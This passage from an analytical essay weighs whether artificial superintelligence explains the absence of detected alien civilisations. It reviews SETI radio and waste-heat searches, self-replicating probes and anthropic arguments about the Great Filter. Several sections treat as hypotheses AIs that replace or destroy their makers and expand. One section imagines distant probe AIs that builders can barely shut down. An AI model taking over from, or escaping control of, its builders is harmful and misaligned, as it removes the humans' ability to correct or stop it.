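½ × 10 kg × (3,000,000 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

Humanity uses that much energy in a little over two seconds. The probe would need about 10,000 years to travel 100 light years and about ten million to cross the Galaxy.

Ivliev imagines a programme that launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years, one to each of the roughly 10,000 suitable systems within 100 light years. If each probe that arrived safely used local materials to build two or three more, and those did the same, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. He expects the builders to limit the copying, partly because Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that uncontrolled probes could infect the Galaxy.

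The mass is the most doubtful of these figures, because ten kilograms is very little for a machine that has to slow down, find materials and start a factory after thousands of years in space. The energy figure also leaves out the engine's inefficiency. But the argument would still hold if the energy estimate were much too low. A 100-tonne probe would need 10,000 times as much energy, which is about six hours of humanity's present use.

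Ivliev puts the choice as a comparison. A backup is worth making if

p × V > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the programme as a share of its energy budget. To compare the two sides, we can measure V as the share of its budget that the civilisation would give up to be sure of surviving. Suppose that V is 10 per cent and p is only one in 1,000. Backups are then worth up to 0.01 per cent of the budget. At humanity's present energy use, one small probe a year would take less than a hundred-thousandth of one per cent, so the real cost could be 1,000 times higher and the programme would still be worthwhile.

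The comparison also answers Smart's argument. A civilisation can spend nearly all its energy on inner space and a tiny amount on backups. It would go without backups only if it faced no risk, did not care about its long-term survival, or valued a little extra computing more than any protection backups could give.

The formula leaves out another reason to refuse, which is that a distant copy may change over time and become a rival. Ivliev says the builders would keep the power to shut their probes down, but an order sent across the Galaxy takes up to 100,000 years to arrive. An AI might decide that it had more to fear from its own descendants than from natural disasters. This would explain the silence only if almost every AI reached the same conclusion, and Ivliev's central point is that universal refusal is unlikely when goals differ.

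#### Why missing probes still count as evidence

Ivliev's civilisations would be very hard to see, because their probes are light, spend long periods inactive and communicate rarely. Successful civilisations could be all around us without producing much waste heat. That possibility could help defend the silence version, but Ivliev prefers the explanation that no such civilisation existed within range to the idea that every one of them stayed hidden. He argues that if backups are useful and need few resources, any old civilisation within range should have left some in or near the Solar System, so he takes the absence of any known probe as evidence that there were none. On his view, the obstacle comes before a civilisation can build self-extending industry in space, a stage he guesses humanity might reach in 50 to 200 years.

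The strength of this evidence depends on how likely we were to find a probe if one were here. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the Solar System contains probes. If the searches so far had only a 1 per cent chance of finding one that was here, their failure lowers that probability to 49.7 per cent. If a thorough survey had a 90 per cent chance, its failure would lower the probability to about 9 per cent.

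Ivliev admits that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped and that quiet expansion is hard to tell from no expansion, so his evidence against hidden civilisations is weak. It could become much stronger if astronomers examined the Moon, the asteroids and the stable orbits where a small machine could survive for millions of years, and found nothing.

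## Comparing the claim with searches of the sky

Astronomers have searched for radio signals and waste heat from other civilisations and, much less thoroughly, for alien machines in the Solar System. They have found none of these, but what we can infer about ASI from that depends on what the searches could detect.

### Radio signals from nearby stars

Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year programme that started observing in 2016, carried out the best-known radio survey. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (Price, Enriquez and colleagues, 2019) reports on 1,327 stars within about 160 light years, observed with the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia and the Parkes telescope in Australia. The team looked for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces signals that narrow.

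Satellites and mobile phones produce narrow signals too. To exclude these, the astronomers pointed the telescope at a star for five minutes and then away from it for five minutes, and did this three times. A signal from the star should appear in all three observations of the star and in none of the others. The software recorded nearly 52 million signals, of which 21,117 followed this pattern. Price and colleagues inspected these and attributed them all to interference. The method would miss a transmitter that was on for only one minute in every hour.

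They concluded that no transmitter above 2.1 trillion watts (for Green Bank) or 9.1 trillion watts (for Parkes) was sending this kind of signal from any of the stars at the time. *Technosignature Search of 97 Nearby Galaxies* (Choza and colleagues, 2023) tested the same software by adding artificial signals to real data, and found that a detection threshold set at 10 times the noise was really 33 times the noise. The original limits were therefore too low, and the corrected ones are about 6.9 trillion and 30 trillion watts.

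#### Power and direction

These figures assume a transmitter that sends its signal equally in all directions. One that focuses its signal needs far less power. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) gives the example of the radar on the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. It used about a million watts, but its dish made the signal in the beam 20 million times as strong as an unfocused one. To match it, an unfocused transmitter would have needed 20 trillion watts, roughly the rate at which all of humanity uses energy.

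Green Bank would therefore have detected a copy of the Arecibo radar at any of the stars it observed, if the beam pointed at Earth. That beam covers only about one part in 20 million of the sky. To be detected, a signal sent equally in all directions would have needed a transmitter using about a third as much power as all of humanity.

Assuming that interference would hide half of all real signals, Price and colleagues calculated that less than 0.37 per cent of stars have a transmitter above their limit in the best-covered band. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, repeated the calculation with the same assumption and got 0.6 per cent.

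Weaker transmitters could be extremely common. Wright and colleagues calculated that an earlier Breakthrough Listen survey of 692 stars could not rule out a network of million-watt transmitters that send in all directions and are spaced about one light year apart.

A civilisation that wanted to be noticed could make detection easy. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, imagines one 650 light years away that has used large space telescopes to pick out about 600 Earth-like planets and aims a separate 60-million-watt transmitter at each. If the beam were just wide enough to cover the Earth's orbit, the signal would arrive about ten billion times as strong as the weakest that narrow-band searches can detect. Ordinary sky surveys might then have picked it up by accident, but astronomers' software usually deletes very strong, narrow-band signals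 as interference, and Croft thinks it would almost certainly have deleted this one.

At the frequency Zuckerman chose, sending such a beam takes an array of antennas about 1,000 kilometres across. A civilisation that died a century or two after inventing radio would probably never build one. His argument applies to old civilisations that are trying hard to make contact, so it has little bearing on either version of the ASI claim.

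#### How much of the radio search is done

Wright and colleagues estimated what share of all possible radio signals astronomers have looked for. They described signals by strength, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation, how often the signal repeats, and the position of the transmitter in space. They included transmitters at least as strong as the Arecibo radar, out to about 33,000 light years. The searches up to 2018 had covered about six parts in a billion billion (6 × 10⁻¹⁸) of the possibilities. If the possibilities were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly enough to fill a large hot tub. The 1,327-star survey covers about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ by the same measure.

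The result depends heavily on the definition. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites an earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues that ranges from 0.07 millilitres if a transmitter lasts 100 years to 2,100 litres if it lasts three billion. If Garrett is right that civilisations transmit only briefly, searches so far have covered very little of what they need to cover.

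The share searched also differs from the probability that we would have found a signal. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the calculation treats all possibilities alike, including some that may have no chance of containing a signal. The calculation also gives heavy weight to high frequencies. If civilisations favour a few obvious frequencies, astronomers may have covered much more of the relevant possibilities than the share suggests.

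#### Searches in 2026

If Garrett is right that strong narrow signals are a passing phase, a more mature civilisation might still give off a faint radio glow from its many weak devices. Croft, who works for Breakthrough Listen, looked for such a glow in November 2026. He used a survey that had mapped most of the sky several times since 2017 and measured the radio emission at the positions of about 210,000 stars within 330 light years.

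He found 51 stars with a radio source so close that chance would explain only one or two of them. Fifty are known natural emitters, and the remaining source turned out not to be at the star. From this he calculated that fewer than about one in 6,700 apparently single stars like the Sun, or somewhat hotter or cooler, has a steady transmitter above two billion billion watts, which is 100,000 times humanity's total energy use. Red dwarfs, which make up about three-quarters of the sample, are harder to judge because their flares can look like a transmitter.

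The survey covers many more stars than the 2019 one but is much less sensitive to total power. At its typical sensitivity, it could detect the Earth's present radio leakage only within about a quarter of a light year, and the nearest star is more than four light years away. It therefore rules out only civilisations whose radio emissions are much stronger than ours.

Another 2026 search addressed Garrett's complaint that telescopes cover too little of the sky. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a search of the whole visible sky at 50 to 86 megahertz, a range few earlier searches had included. Dishes that point at one star at a time still set the strictest limits for nearby stars.

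### Waste heat from stars and galaxies

Waste heat leaves in all directions, so unlike a radio beam, it doesn't have to be aimed at us for us to detect it. Astronomers searching for waste heat usually look for Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors that surround a star and capture much of its light. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives the likely temperature of a Dyson sphere as 200 to 400 degrees above absolute zero. It would shine most brightly in the infrared, at wavelengths of about 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre. The dust around young stars and red giants looks much the same in the infrared.

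Griffith and colleagues (2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies for this heat. Wright and colleagues summarise the result as showing that none of them contains a civilisation that captures more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. This is a weak limit, since a successor AI could enclose half the stars in its galaxy and stay below it. Wright and colleagues call it a necessary first step and reject the suggestion that it tightly constrains advanced civilisations.

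Searches of individual stars can detect much smaller projects. Early searches with two infrared satellites found no Dyson spheres. In 2024 Matías Suazo and his colleagues on Project Hephaistos looked for partly built spheres around about five million stars and found seven red dwarfs that gave off more infrared than the team could easily explain.

Later that year Garrett and two colleagues found radio sources close to three of the seven. They concluded that these were probably distant, dusty galaxies lying almost directly behind the stars, and that similar galaxies could account for the other four. An infrared telescope that cannot separate the star from the galaxy records their combined heat. The candidates had looked promising because red dwarfs rarely have so much dust of their own.

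These searches can also detect only enormous projects. Capturing a tenth of the Sun's light would provide about two trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. A civilisation could therefore be far larger than ours and still give off too little heat for them to detect.

### Machines in the Solar System

People can cross the Earth in a day or two, yet most places on it show no obvious sign of them. Wright and colleagues use this comparison to argue that visitors could have passed through the Solar System without settling it. They consider the current absence of alien machines in the Solar System quite uncertain, because astronomers have searched so little for them.

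Zuckerman is more confident. He takes the lack of evidence for probes to suggest that no civilisation has passed within about 100 light years of Earth in the past few billion years. But he expects a probe to be in orbit around the Earth, where we might notice it. We could miss a broken one buried in the Moon's dust. We could even miss a ten-kilogram probe of the kind Ivliev describes on the Moon's surface, because the best pictures from lunar orbit show details no smaller than about half a metre.

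Ellery asks what self-replicating probes would leave behind. Asteroids are an obvious source of raw materials, but he concludes that traces of mining them would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. He considers the Moon an ideal base for manufacturing and thinks a probe could build simple nuclear reactors there from local materials.

Waste from the reactors would contain unusual amounts of neodymium-144 and barium-137 compared with thorium, a natural radioactive metal, because splitting uranium produces unstable atoms that decay into these two isotopes. The unusual proportions would last long after the machines had stopped working. To detect them, we would have to sample the ground where the waste lies, and nobody knows where that is.

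Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon, perhaps a machine that can build almost anything, in return for the materials it took. This idea is much more speculative than the one about reactors, since it requires the builders to believe in giving something back for what they use.

Astronomers can check an object for radio signals very thoroughly if it is nearby. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports that astronomers used a very large Chinese telescope for about four hours to observe the third known object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space. They traced seven unusual signals to the telescope's own electronics. The search would have detected a transmitter of about three thousandths of a watt, far weaker than a mobile phone, but it could not have detected an inactive machine, which transmits nothing.

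### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares five explanations with the three kinds of search. "Destruction, no survivor" means that neither the makers nor their machines survive the disaster.

| Hypothesis | Radio | Waste heat | Objects in the Solar System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare life | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Destruction, no survivor | One or two brief sources in the Galaxy at a time | Nothing on a large scale | Nothing |
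| Expanding successor AI | Uncertain, since it may use narrow beams | Strong, from many stars | Machines, or signs of large-scale mining |
| Quiet survivor | Brief early signals, then nothing we recognise | Too weak to detect | Possibly a few small, inactive probes |
| Common successful expansion | Uncertain, but probably many sources | Strong, from many stars | Machines, or signs of large-scale mining |

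Present data count against the idea that AIs replace their builders and then expand through space, and also against the idea that civilizations commonly survive and expand. In either case, we would probably have noticed large projects, unless the expansion began recently or far away. Even if we found such a project, we could not tell which had happened, because heat from a Dyson sphere looks the same whether the builders are alive or their machines have replaced them.

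The data fit three explanations: life is rare, ASI destroys civilizations and does not outlast them, or ASI outlasts them but stays quiet. No search so far can distinguish between any two of these. The ASI claim is consistent with the data only in versions where we would expect to see almost nothing.

#### Two nulls of very different strength

Garrett cites both the failure of radio searches and the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations. The two are not equally informative, though people often treat them as if they were.

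Suppose that every civilisation in the Galaxy sends a signal that the Green Bank or Parkes telescope could detect. If there are two such civilisations among 100 billion stars, the chance that either is at one of the 1,327 stars in the survey is about one in 40 million. If there are 10,000, the chance of finding one is about one in 7,500. With a million, it is about 1.3 per cent. In all three cases the survey was almost certain to find nothing, so its result does not help us choose between them.

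The search of 100,000 galaxies covers far more civilisations. Assuming it would have detected every galaxy above the 85 per cent limit, at most about one galaxy in 33,000 is above it, with 95 per cent confidence. If each galaxy has produced 50 million civilisations, as Garrett's birth rate implies, fewer than one civilisation in 1.7 trillion can have taken over a galaxy to that extent.

The mistake can favour either side. Someone may count the radio result as evidence for a Great Filter, although it would have been the same in a Galaxy with a million transmitters. Someone else may dismiss the lack of any sign of aliens because astronomers have searched so little, the equivalent of a hot tub's worth of the ocean. That comparison applies to radio signals, and does not explain why nobody has taken Jupiter apart or enclosed the stars of nearby galaxies.

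### Observations that could separate the hypotheses

Searching for traces of dead civilisations would be the best way to tell whether civilisations are destroyed or life is rare. If nearly all of Garrett's 50 million civilisations have died, there is one dead civilisation for every 2,000 stars, and the nearest would typically be about 70 light years away. If life is rare, there may be none in the Galaxy.

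Detecting a civilisation while it is still transmitting would be much harder, because only one or two would exist at a time, typically tens of thousands of light years away. The power needed for detection rises with the square of the distance, so a search would need to be about 12,000 times as sensitive as the Green Bank survey to pick up an Arecibo-like beam from 30,000 light years away. It would also have to cover most of the Galaxy, and the beam would have to be pointing at us.

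The longer ruins last, the easier they would be to find. One possible trace is a dense belt of satellites around a planet. Ellery mentions that such a belt could block about one part in 10,000 of the star's light when it passed in front. We would see this dimming only if the planet's orbit lined up with us, as about one Earth-like orbit in 200 does. The table assumes that every civilisation leaves such a belt and that one civilisation arises per century.

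| How long the belt lasts | Belts in the Galaxy at one time | Stars per belt | Stars to watch to see one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 | 1 billion | 200 billion |
| 10 million years | 100,000 | 1 million | 200 million |
| 1 billion years | 10 million | 10,000 | 2 million |

If belts lasted a billion years, astronomers would have to monitor about two million stars, nearly all those within about 700 light years, for at least a year each and measure their brightness to better than one part in 10,000. If belts lasted only 10,000 years, the Galaxy would not have enough stars for astronomers to expect even one detection. Garrett recommends wide surveys for unusual dimming with instruments such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, though their main advantage is the number of stars they cover.

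A more serious problem is that the Earth's satellites are far too sparse to cause a visible dip. A civilisation that died within 200 years of inventing radio might never launch enough satellites to cause one, so finding no belts would barely count against the destruction version. Finding several belts, however, would be strong evidence against the idea that life is rare.

Detecting a quiet survivor would require different observations. Humanity's waste heat is only about one part in 6,000 of the heat the Earth gives off anyway. To detect a survivor that produced as much waste heat as we do, astronomers would have to separate the planet's light from its star's and measure the planet's heat to better than one part in 6,000. They would also need to know how much heat the planet would give off if nobody lived there. A careful search of the Moon for small machines or reactor waste is more practical,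 but it would reveal only a survivor that had sent something here.

None of these traces would show that ASI destroyed the civilization. A ring of dead satellites would look the same after a nuclear war, an epidemic or an ASI takeover. The clearest sign of a takeover would be industry still running on a planet where its makers could no longer live, but finding it would refute the version of the claim in which nothing survives.

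## Working out what the silence implies for humanity's chances

We cannot tell from any search so far whether other civilisations never arose, died out or went quiet. The silence can still change our estimate of humanity's chances, because each explanation implies something different about our future. How much we should change the estimate depends on what we believed beforehand and whether we count our own existence as evidence.

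### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hoped Mars would prove lifeless because he reasoned that independent life there would make the Great Filter more likely to lie ahead of us. The filter acts either before humanity's stage of development or after it. If life had started independently on Mars, it would have started twice around one star, and Bostrom infers that it must then have started millions of times across the Galaxy. The origin of life could not then be the rare step, which would leave fewer candidates in our past.

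The closer any life found on Mars was to our own stage, the worse the news would be for our chances. Bacteria would still leave room for a filter in our past, for example at the change from simple to complex cells, which took about 1.8 billion years on Earth. A fossil of a many-celled animal would rule out that step too. A skeleton like a vertebrate's would leave so few past steps where the filter could be that Bostrom thought it would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover". *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) applies the same rule to life found anywhere.

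The argument works only for life with a separate origin. Impacts have thrown pieces of Mars as far as the Earth, so Martian microbes could be related to us. If they are, finding them would show only that life can travel between neighbouring planets.

Finding no life on Mars would be good news, but it wouldn't show that humanity will survive. Bostrom points out that there may be one filter behind us and another ahead, so humanity could be the only intelligent species the Galaxy has ever produced and still destroy itself.

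### A worked example

Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that humanity is alone in the Galaxy and that 1,000 other civilisations have reached our stage. In either case, the person considers three possibilities for the usual fate of such civilisations, and expects humanity to share it:

- A silent end (20 per cent). The civilisation dies and leaves so little that we would notice only one in 10,000.
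- An expanding successor AI (30 per cent). It replaces its makers, and we would notice three in ten.
- Success (50 per cent). The makers survive and expand, and we would again notice three in ten.

If humanity is alone, the sky is certain to be silent. If there are 1,000 other civilisations and they usually end silently, the chance that we notice none of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If their AIs usually expand, with or without their makers, the chance is 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. We get the last column of the table by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of silence, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

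| Other civilisations | Usual fate | Starting probability | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Silent end | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| None | Successor AI | 15% | 100% | 25% |
| None | Success | 25% | 100% | 42% |
| 1,000 | Silent end | 10% | 90% | 15% |
| 1,000 | Successor AI or success | 40% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The chance that humanity is alone rises from 50 to about 85 per cent. The chance of a silent end rises from 20 to about 32 per cent, while the chance of a successor AI falls from 30 to about 25 per cent and the chance of success from 50 to about 42 per cent. In this example, the silence is only moderately bad news.

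The result depends heavily on how common the person thought civilisations were. Someone who was already 99 per cent sure that humanity is alone should keep the chance of a silent end at about 20 per cent. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that the 1,000 other civilisations existed should raise it to about 96 per cent. The wide uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues found about the origin of life therefore makes the silence less alarming.

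The silence leaves the odds between a takeover by an expanding AI and success at three to five, because we would have noticed either one equally easily. In the example, the silence makes such a takeover less likely overall, though many people mistakenly treat the empty sky as a warning that AI will take over and spread.

The odds would change if one of the two were much harder to see than the other. If we could notice only one successful civilisation in 1,000, perhaps because the others live quietly, the probability of success would be 50 per cent and that of the successor AI 22 per cent.

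We can also add Bostrom's Martian life to the example. Suppose independent life on Mars is ten times as likely if civilisations are common as if humanity is alone. Finding it would then lower the chance that humanity is alone from 85 to about 36 per cent. The chance of a silent end would rise to about 72 per cent, and the chance of success would fall to about 18 per cent.

### When a discovery could be good news

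The example assumes that how often civilisations arise has nothing to do with what happens to them. Verendel and Häggström (2017), in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, examined Bostrom's argument with a Bayesian analysis and found that the answer can depend on this assumption. Their model has three unknown probabilities:

- r is the chance that a suitable planet develops primitive life.
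- s is the chance that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours.
- q is the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe.

With N suitable planets, the chance of silence is (1 − rsq)ᴺ, so silence is evidence that at least one of r, s and q is small. Finding primitive life on a planet would then be evidence that r is large, and finding a civilisation like ours would be evidence that both r and s are large.

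Verendel and Häggström tried three sets of starting beliefs. In the first, each probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the second, each is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, which gives more weight to very small values. The third has the same spread, but r, s and q are always equal. They tried it because some universes may be conducive to complexity at every level and others at none. The table gives the average estimate of q under each set of beliefs, assuming 10²² planets, about the number they suggest.

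| Starting beliefs | Silence only | Silence and primitive life | Silence and a civilisation like ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 3.8% | 2.0% | About 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Independent, spread over powers of ten | 0.42% | 0.35% | About 10⁻²¹ |
| Always equal, spread over powers of ten | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 29 million |

The first two rows support Bostrom. Finding primitive life lowers our prospects a little, and finding a second civilisation at our stage lowers them almost to nothing. In the third row, the discoveries are good news, because each one suggests that the universe is more favourable to complexity in general. But the good news is very limited, since q is only one in 29 million even after the better discovery.

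Verendel and Häggström accept the obvious objection that nobody should be certain that r, s and q are equal, but they show that a discovery can still be good news when we give every other combination a little weight. A more basic problem is that we have no independent evidence for any set of starting beliefs and very little data to correct a bad one. Verendel and Häggström call all such conclusions highly tentative.

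They also left out the fact that life on Earth led to us. They agreed with Bostrom, though not everyone does, that we can learn nothing about r and s from it, because every observer will find that its own planet produced observers.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if we were chosen from all the observers who might have existed, so a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it places in our situation.

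Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* describes a version of a thought experiment in which SSA and SIA give different answers. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. You are one of these people and cannot see your number. Under SSA, you should think heads and tails equally likely, whereas under SIA you should be 99 per cent sure of tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people.

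You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only one person in 100 is after tails, so the news favours heads by 100 to one. Under SSA you should be 99 per cent sure of heads. Under SIA the two effects cancel, and you should think heads and tails equally likely.

#### Applying the rules to the Galaxy

To apply SIA to the worked example, we multiply each world's probability by the number of civilisations at our stage, which is one if humanity is alone and 1,001 otherwise. The world with 1,000 neighbours where civilisations usually end silently had a probability of 15 per cent after we accounted for the silence, and SIA raises it to more than 99 per cent. The probability that humanity ends silently also rises above 99 per cent, while the probability that it succeeds falls to about 0.3 per cent.

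This result favours silence in general, whether civilisations die or survive unseen. If the person had assigned a quarter of the original 20 per cent to unseen survivors, they would still account for a quarter of the silent worlds.

Under SSA, the result depends on which observers we count. If we count only civilisations at our stage, they all see the same silent sky, so the chance of a silent end stays at 32 per cent. If we also count people who live later, success becomes less likely, because an expanding civilisation would have a huge number of members and we would be among the very first. This reasoning is known as the Doomsday Argument. *sia and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains that SSA favours worlds in which people we might be outnumber those we know we are not.

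If expansion produces 1,000 times as many observers as have lived so far, the probability of success drops to about 0.1 per cent. The probability of a silent end rises to nearly 100 per cent if machines count as observers, but if they don't, it is 56 per cent, and a successor AI gets the other 44. This is a weak basis for a forecast because the answer changes so much with a philosophical question about machines.

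The Doomsday Argument may also overstate the danger. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) analyses a model in which civilisations are either small or very large and face several independent threats. If a person starts out thinking that every fraction of civilisations surviving each threat is equally likely, the argument lowers the odds of survival much less than its simple version suggests.

### Grace's argument for a late filter

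Grace's 2010 argument combines SIA with the Great Filter:

1. Under SIA, we should favour worlds with many civilisations at our stage.
2. A world has more of them if the steps before our stage are easy.
3. The silence shows that the whole path, from dead matter to visible expansion, is very hard.
4. The hard part therefore probably lies ahead of us.

The effect of SIA can be very large. Suppose we infer from the silence that only one star in ten billion produces an expanding civilisation. We don't know how that chance divides between reaching our stage and getting past it, so we give equal weight to each power of ten for the chance of reaching our stage. Before we apply SIA, there is a 10 per cent chance that more than one star in ten produces a civilisation like ours. Applying SIA raises this to 90 per cent. If more than one star in ten does produce such a civilisation, humanity's chance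 of expanding is below one in a billion.

In an example from Grace that Xu quotes, someone thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects a small future filter at most. After applying SIA, that person should still be fairly confident that the future filter is large.

In her 2010 thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace tested SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning, a rule that treats everything we know, including our particular memories, as evidence. SIA and the third rule reliably implied that people underestimate the risk of extinction, while SSA gave a different answer for some settings of the model. Grace warns that at most one of the three rules can be correct, but in her post *anthropic principles agree on bigger future* she stresses that all three mostly lead to the same conclusion.

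SIA and SSA can also reinforce each other. In the coin-toss example they cancelled, because we knew exactly how many people shared our situation. We do not know how many civilisations are at our stage, and *sia and the two dimensional doomsday argument* concludes that under this uncertainty SIA strengthens the doomsday shift.

#### Objections to the argument

*sia wont doom you*, by someone who had at first accepted Grace's argument, objects that it ignores time. Many civilisations at our stage today would imply a late filter only if others had reached that stage long enough ago to have spread by now. If nearly all of them had appeared in the last million years, we would expect silence even without a late filter. The simple version of the argument does have this gap, but to avoid its conclusion we have to suppose that civilisations appeared almost simultaneously around stars whose ages differ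 by billions of years.

Another objection is that SIA leads to absurd confidence in other cases. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physicists are about to test two theories that they consider equally likely, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to run the experiment, because under SIA the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people would still run it. Grace's argument has the same form, since it draws a nearly certain conclusion about the future from the number of observers alone.

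Xu presents an objection, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, that accepts SIA but reverses the result. A civilisation that spread between galaxies might run computer simulations of earlier people, who would think they were in our situation. If it produced a trillion times as many such observers per galaxy as natural planets do, SIA would favour that world over a galaxy full of doomed civilisations by a trillion to one. We should then conclude that we are probably simulated, and we could learn little from SIA about late filters outside the simulation. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports the same result from a detailed model, in which SIA does not imply doom when simulations are included.

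Many readers will find this conclusion too strange to believe. Grace's conclusion also rests only on counting observers, so anyone who dismisses this one for that reason should dismiss Grace's too. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA.

### Surveys of other galaxies

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reached a similar result without assuming that the Galaxy is crowded. In their model, civilisations at our stage appear at random across the universe at a rate γ. A fraction q of them go on to expand in all directions at a speed v, measured as a share of the speed of light, and fill every galaxy they reach. New civilisations like ours can appear only in the space that remains. The number of observers in our situation is therefore proportional to

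γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe, and the exponential is the share of space that nobody has filled. Olson and Ord gave every power of ten for γ the same starting weight. When they added up the results for all values of γ, it dropped out and left 1/(qv³s). Under SIA, a person should therefore divide their starting probability for each q by q, divide their starting probability for each v by v³, and rescale.

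If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that half of all civilisations expand and that one in 200 does, the adjustment should make them 99 per cent sure of the lower figure. It changes estimates of speed even more. Someone who thought the practical limit was equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower limit.

Astronomers could search other galaxies for such expansion. Finding none would raise the estimate of v again, and a perfect search would restore it to its original value. The estimate of q would not recover at all, because the number of expanding civilisations that astronomers should see depends on γ multiplied by q, and if they see none, γ may be lower than we thought. By this reasoning, even a perfect search that found nothing could not reassure us about survival, and only humanity's own expansion would restore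 the original estimate.

Olson and Ord argue that a low q is worrying even though civilisations might stay at home by choice, because q is a product of separate chances, such as surviving until the technology exists and then deciding to use it. The same adjustment applies to each chance, so the estimated risk of extinction also rises.

The main objection is that the result depends on SIA, and the simulation argument applies to it too. Olson and Ord accept that there are reasons to doubt SIA and suggest a test. If SIA and their model are right, very fast spacecraft should be unexpectedly hard to build, and projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims for a fifth of the speed of light, should run into trouble. If such a project succeeded, it would discredit both the prediction about speed and the warning about extinction. Failure would be weaker evidence, because difficult engineering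 projects often fail for ordinary reasons.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, started from a different puzzle, which is that humanity seems to have arrived remarkably early. If intelligence requires several hard steps, most of it should appear around small stars that will shine for far longer than the Sun. By their calculation, more than 99 per cent of advanced life would then appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

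Their explanation is a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and prevent newcomers like us from appearing there. Once they have filled the universe, no more young civilisations can arise, so those that do arise must be early. The model has three parameters, which the researchers estimated from three observations:

- The number of hard steps comes from the timing of evolution on Earth.
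- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date, which they treat as typical of the dates when such civilisations begin.
- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we don't see any.

Grabby civilisations could exist without our seeing any, even though the absence of visible aliens usually suggests that there are none. If they expand at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion. They have therefore already taken many of the places from which they could have been seen, and observers they haven't reached are more likely to see no grabby civilisation than to see one. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

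#### The ratio of quiet to loud civilisations

The model has consequences for humanity if each grabby civilisation begins as a quiet one. If there are R quiet civilisations for every grabby one, a quiet civilisation has a one in R chance of becoming grabby. With six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues calculated how large R must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation:

| Where and when | Ratio needed |
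|---|---|
| Active anywhere that we could now be seeing | Over 1,000 |
| Ever existed in our Galaxy | Over 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | Over 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. If it lasts only 200, as Garrett proposes, the ratio in the last row rises to more than 50 billion. In this model, if the Galaxy contains even one of Garrett's short-lived civilisations, humanity's chance of expanding is below one in 50 billion. People who are hopeful about humanity's future should therefore expect searches for alien signals to fail. The median answer to a question one of the researchers asked on Twitter implied a ratio of only about 2.5 for humanity. Hanson and colleagues add that SIA would favour higher ratios in proportion to their size.

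One weakness is that the puzzle disappears if the hard-steps model is wrong, as Mills and his colleagues argued. Another weakness is the assumption that expansion is visible. Ivliev argues that the absence of any visible frontier makes loud, galaxy-wide civilisations unlikely but does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that we have not yet learned to recognise the changes that expanding civilisations make, and accept that we could not then infer from the silence how fast anyone expands.

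A successor AI that filled a million galaxies would count as a grabby civilisation, just as it would count towards q in Olson and Ord's model. A low ratio would therefore give us more reason to expect expansion from Earth, but humans might have no part in it.

### When two warnings are better than one

We may have evidence for two dangers, an unfriendly AI and a late Great Filter. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that convincing evidence for both may be more reassuring than evidence for only one. The two dangers tend to exclude each other, because an unfriendly AI that expanded would be visible and so could not explain the silence. Miller built Bayesian models of someone who receives evidence for two dangers but knows that at most one can be real.

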